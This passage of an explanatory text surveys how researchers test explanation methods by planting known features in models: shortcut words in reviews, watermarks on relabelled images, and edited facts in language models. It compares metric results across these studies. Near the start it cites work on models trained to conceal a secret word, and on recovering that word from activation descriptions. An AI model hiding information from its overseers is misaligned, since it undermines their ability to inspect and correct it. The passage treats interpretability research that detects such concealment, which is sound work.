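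Šekrst and Geld go too far, however, in concluding that such descriptions can't be verified. Researchers can plant a secret in a model and see whether the descriptions reveal it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues did this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) with models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word from most of them. This is evidence that the descriptions can contain information a model was trained to hide, though it doesn't guarantee that they would reveal a motive nobody planted.

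Šekrst and Geld also propose a way to test a description of an ordinary model. Researchers would separate the part that identifies the state from the part that describes its role, edit the second part, and rebuild the activation. If the activation stayed the same, the score would not support the claim about the state's role, and they would mark that claim as unverified. If it changed, they could steer the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment. Suppose the bank used a language model, and the verbaliser described one of its states as "application sent after midnight, a sign of fraud". The bank could change "fraud" to "poor budgeting" and see whether the model started asking applicants for a record of their spending instead of proof of identity.

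## Trying the tests on models whose reasoning is known

Researchers can build or alter a network so that they know part of its reasoning, then check whether an explanation method finds that part. For example, researchers trained a model to hide a secret word, so they could tell whether descriptions of its activations revealed the word. This approach is the main reply to the claim that explanations have no ground truth. It can also be used to test a metric, by checking whether a true explanation gets a better score than a false one. These tests depend on the researchers being right about how the network reasons, and they have sometimes been wrong.

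### What predicts the label and what the model uses

Suppose the bank invents 10,000 applicants, decides who repays by a formula that uses only their debts, and trains a network on the result. It then marks an explanation as correct if the explanation names debts. But if the applicants with large debts also tend to apply at night, the network may have learned to use the hour. A faithful explanation has to name what the network uses, and the bank knows only what determines repayment in its data.

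Some benchmarks confuse the features a model could use with the features it does use. Rawal and colleagues observe that tests on images often count an explanation as good if it highlights the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a subtler case in a later benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues. Its pictures showed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label. A model could do well from the background alone, so the benchmark scored explanations on whether they highlighted only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same pictures, it could also do well from the animal alone, so a heat map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

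### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, one invented word always meant the first label and another always meant the second, whatever the rest of the text said. The procedure was:

1. Copy some of the texts, insert the invented words at random places, and set the labels to match. This made each dataset 20% larger.
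2. Train a model on the original and altered texts together.
3. Test it on new altered texts. A model that has learned the shortcut should get nearly all of them right, and one trained only on the original texts should get half.
4. Check whether an explanation method ranks the invented words highest.

In the third step, the models trained on the shortcuts were right at least 99.7% of the time, while the others were right 50% of the time. Learning the shortcut lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points.

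In two harder shortcuts, the invented word counted only if a second invented word was present, or the order of two invented words decided the label. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, for single sentences from film reviews. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and BERT is a language model built from layers of attention. A gradient gives each word a list of numbers, which researchers reduce to one score, here either the list's length (the square root of the sum of squares) or its average.

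| | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: order | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was a poor choice for the LSTM. The length of the gradient found almost every planted word in BERT, but only about half in the LSTM when the shortcut used two words. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM. Taking the gradient's average instead of its length, a detail many users would never notice, ruined the results on BERT. LIME had beaten gradients on every score in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion tests, but here it did worse than the length of the gradient on BERT. This fits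 the suspicion that deletion metrics favour LIME, though the two studies used different models.

The accuracy check in the third step is convincing for the one-word shortcut but weaker for the word in context. The second word was present in every test example, so a model that did not use it would still have been right every time. To encourage the model to learn the full rule, Bastings and colleagues also put single words from the pair into ordinary training texts without changing the labels. But if the model had still learned only half the rule, a method that found just one of the two words would have been correct. LIME, which alters the text and measures how the output changes, found 84% of the planted words in that LSTM, so both words probably did matter in most cases.

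### Making everything else useless

A model trained on film reviews can use a planted word together with the ordinary words. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by changing some of the labels before they planted anything. They kept each label with probability *r* and otherwise switched it to the other one. If *r* is 0.5, nothing in the original image or text predicts the new label. They then planted a feature that did predict it, such as a watermark on every picture with a positive label. A model that is right more often than the larger of *r* and 1 − *r* must be using the planted feature, unless it was lucky on a small test set.

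They also worked out how much of the credit the planted feature should get in a nearly perfect model, using Shapley values, the definition of credit that SHAP tries to estimate:

planted feature's share ≥ 1.5 − *r*

| Original labels kept | Best accuracy without the planted feature | Planted feature's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 80–100% |
| 90% | 90% | 60–100% |
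| 100% | 100% | 50–100% |

So the researchers know exactly what the model uses only when everything else in the input is useless. As the original features become more informative, the model becomes more like an ordinary one, but the researchers know less about what it uses.

In the main image experiment, Zhou and colleagues set *r* to 0.5 and trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species. Each network's pictures had one planted change: blurring, a shift in brightness or colour, noise, or a watermark. Seventy networks were right more than 95% of the time, and almost all of the total score in each of their heat maps should have been in the changed region. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of the score in regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture.

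The methods were better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing. A network can reasonably label a picture negative because the picture has no watermark, so Zhou and colleagues counted the place where the watermark would have been as part of the correct explanation. Earlier benchmarks had often left that place out, so they could mark a correct explanation as wrong.

One study tested attention on beer reviews with random labels. It changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models were over 97% accurate, so they had to be using the articles. But over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention on average, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is good evidence against reading attention as a heat map over words. It is weaker evidence that attention misrepresents the model's last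 step, because that step uses hidden states, each of which also reflects the surrounding words.

### Computing each part's contribution

Instead of making sure that the model uses a certain feature, researchers can remove each feature and measure what the model does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, explicitly separate the features responsible for the label from those that influence the model, and define the right answer by the second:

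importance of a part = output for the whole input − output without that part

This is a deletion test, but with inputs designed to avoid its usual problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started from a dataset by Hesse and colleagues, which contains invented pictures of birds made of separate parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. Some of its training pictures have parts missing, so a bird without wings resembles pictures the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into silhouettes, then converted each outline into a series of distances from the centre. They also made a table of invented data with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

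None of the nine explanation methods they tested did well on all three kinds of data. On the table, where a perfect similarity score is 1, the gradient scored 0.98. The next best method scored 0.78, and SHAP scored 0.60. But the gradient had an advantage. For the table, "removing" a feature meant lowering it by one step, so the right answer was

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × gradient

The benchmark's ground truth was therefore almost the same quantity that the gradient computes. SHAP instead compares the input with a reference point, so its lower score doesn't show that it makes that comparison badly. Rawal and colleagues' objection to metrics that share an explanation method's assumptions applies here too.

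Even with a fixed right answer, researchers have to choose how to compare an explanation with it. On the silhouettes, integrated gradients scored 0.38 for similarity and LIME scored 0.29. But another measure tested whether important places scored higher than random ones, with 0.5 expected from guessing. On that measure, LIME scored 0.93 and integrated gradients 0.51. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think LIME did well there because it worked with whole regions and so gave little importance to the background, even though it often chose the wrong part of the bird.

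Like other tests that remove one part at a time, this one assigns zero importance to each of two reasons when either is enough by itself.

### Editing a fact to make one explanation true

Planted words and removed wings can test attributions, but testing a written explanation requires a false alternative that still makes sense. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zaman and Srivastava, creates one by changing what a language model believes. Suppose one copy of the model is made to believe that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. If asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "she is a researcher" is the faithful explanation and "she is a lawyer" is the unfaithful one.

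Zaman and Srivastava made such pairs for four tasks:

- *Fact-checking*, as in the Rihanna example.
- *Analogies*. Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? A model could reach "France" because both are capitals, or only because both are cities. In one copy, they changed some of the capitals, so that the first reason no longer worked.
- *Counting*. How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? If a model believes that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, the answer is still two.
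- *Reasoning in several steps*. Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? The edits gave Genghis Khan seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, which was still more than Caesar's three.

In the main experiments, they "edited" the model by stating the new fact in its prompt, and wrote the explanations in advance instead of asking the model for them. They scored each metric by its diagnosticity, here the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation got the higher score.

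They tested CC-SHAP, the inserted-word test, simulatability, and four chain-of-thought tests from Lanham and colleagues, which cut off part of the reasoning, replace it with dots, add a mistake, or reword it. An explanation scores higher on the first three of these four if the answer's probability changes more, but higher on the rewording test if it changes less, because rewording should keep the meaning the same.

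### Which metrics beat chance

Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation after the answer** | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
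| Inserted words | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| **Chain of thought** | | | | |
| Cutting off | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Rewording | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

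No metric reliably beat chance on every task with both models. Rewording was the most consistent, with a statistically significant result in five of eight cases, but it never picked the faithful explanation more than 61% of the time. On fact-checking, the dots test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% of the time for Gemma. Someone who trusted the test in Gemma's case would usually believe the wrong explanation.

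The zeros are probably due to ties, which Zaman and Srivastava count as misses. A metric that only passes or fails an explanation will often give both explanations the same result. Ties are almost guaranteed in the inserted-word test, since an explanation written in advance can't be expected to mention a word that the researchers insert later. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots test to a pass or a failure, its score on Qwen's fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.01. This shows that pass-or-fail metrics are bad at choosing between two explanations, but not that they rate the false one higher or are useless for detecting a serious omission.

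No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning, but that task had only 200 questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage.

### Whether the edit changed the reasoning

The experiment also relies on the model answering because of the edited fact. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two explanations, assuming that the faithful one should get the higher probability. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the edits contradicted very well-known facts. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.90 and 0.94 for Gemma on analogies are hard to interpret because we can't be sure which explanation was faithful.

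This check is also weak, because a model may assign a sentence high probability only because the same fact is in its prompt. Fact-checking gives better evidence that the edit mattered, since an unedited model would answer that Rihanna is a singer. On the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same with or without the edit, so it doesn't show that the edit mattered. A model might recall that Genghis Khan has many living descendants without using the number of his children, and then neither explanation would be faithful.

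*Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the same point about intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A model's answer may agree with the stated step even if the model reached it by a shortcut from the question. The paper's stricter test also changes the step and requires the new answer to follow from the changed version. For the Genghis Khan question, researchers could tell the model that he had one child and see whether the answer changed to no.

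Chains of thought raise a further problem because the explanation is part of the model's input when it produces its answer. Suppose Rihanna is a researcher in the prompt but a lawyer in the reasoning supplied to the model. The model may answer no because that reasoning describes her as a lawyer. The experiment labels the reasoning unfaithful, but if it caused the answer, a metric that gave it a high score would be right.

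Zaman and Srivastava also edited Qwen's weights directly for the three simpler tasks. The metrics' scores correlated strongly with those from the prompt edits (0.90 to 0.96), which they take as evidence that the editing method makes little difference. But simulatability and inserted words scored close to zero both times, which by itself produces a high correlation. Without those two metrics, the published scores give a correlation of 0.89 on analogies, 0.15 on counting and −0.37 on fact-checking. With only six scores for each task, these figures are rough, but they don't support that conclusion. On fact-checking, for example, the dots test's score fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

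The study gives good reason not to assume that these metrics can identify a faithful explanation, but it is weaker evidence that they can't, because some of the pairs may be mislabelled.

### From altered models to ordinary ones

Researchers can't directly test whether these results carry over to ordinary models, because they don't know how those models reason. They can test whether results carry over from one altered model to another, and often the results don't. Bastings and colleagues' ranking of methods changed between the LSTM and BERT, and a method that scored perfectly on one planted word didn't always score well on two. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments with larger Qwen models, the rewording test's score on counting rose from 0.74 to 0.94 as the model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but its score on analogies fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

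Planted shortcuts may resemble real ones. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". This shortcut is several words in a fixed order, much like the ones they planted. Their results also seem to explain why another study, by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, found planted words only 12% to 13% of the time. That study used the average of the gradient, the version that did badly on BERT.

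However, planted reasons are usually simpler and stronger than real ones. An invented word that always decides the label should be easy to find, so missing it is strong evidence against a method, but finding it is only modest evidence that the method would find something subtler. SHAP gave a watermark more of the credit when Zhou and colleagues made it larger, although the networks relied on small watermarks too, and engineers most need help with features that are hard to see.

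Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that has to use a known feature and try their explanation method on it before they explain the real model. The bank could do this with its own kind of network and its own application forms. It could shuffle the repayment records and then make missed repayments depend on a narrow range of values in an existing field, such as postcodes from a few streets. This would resemble the problem with the hour more closely than planting an obvious code in an empty field. If the software still attributed the predictions to debts, the bank would have good reason not to believe its explanation for the 01:40 applicant.
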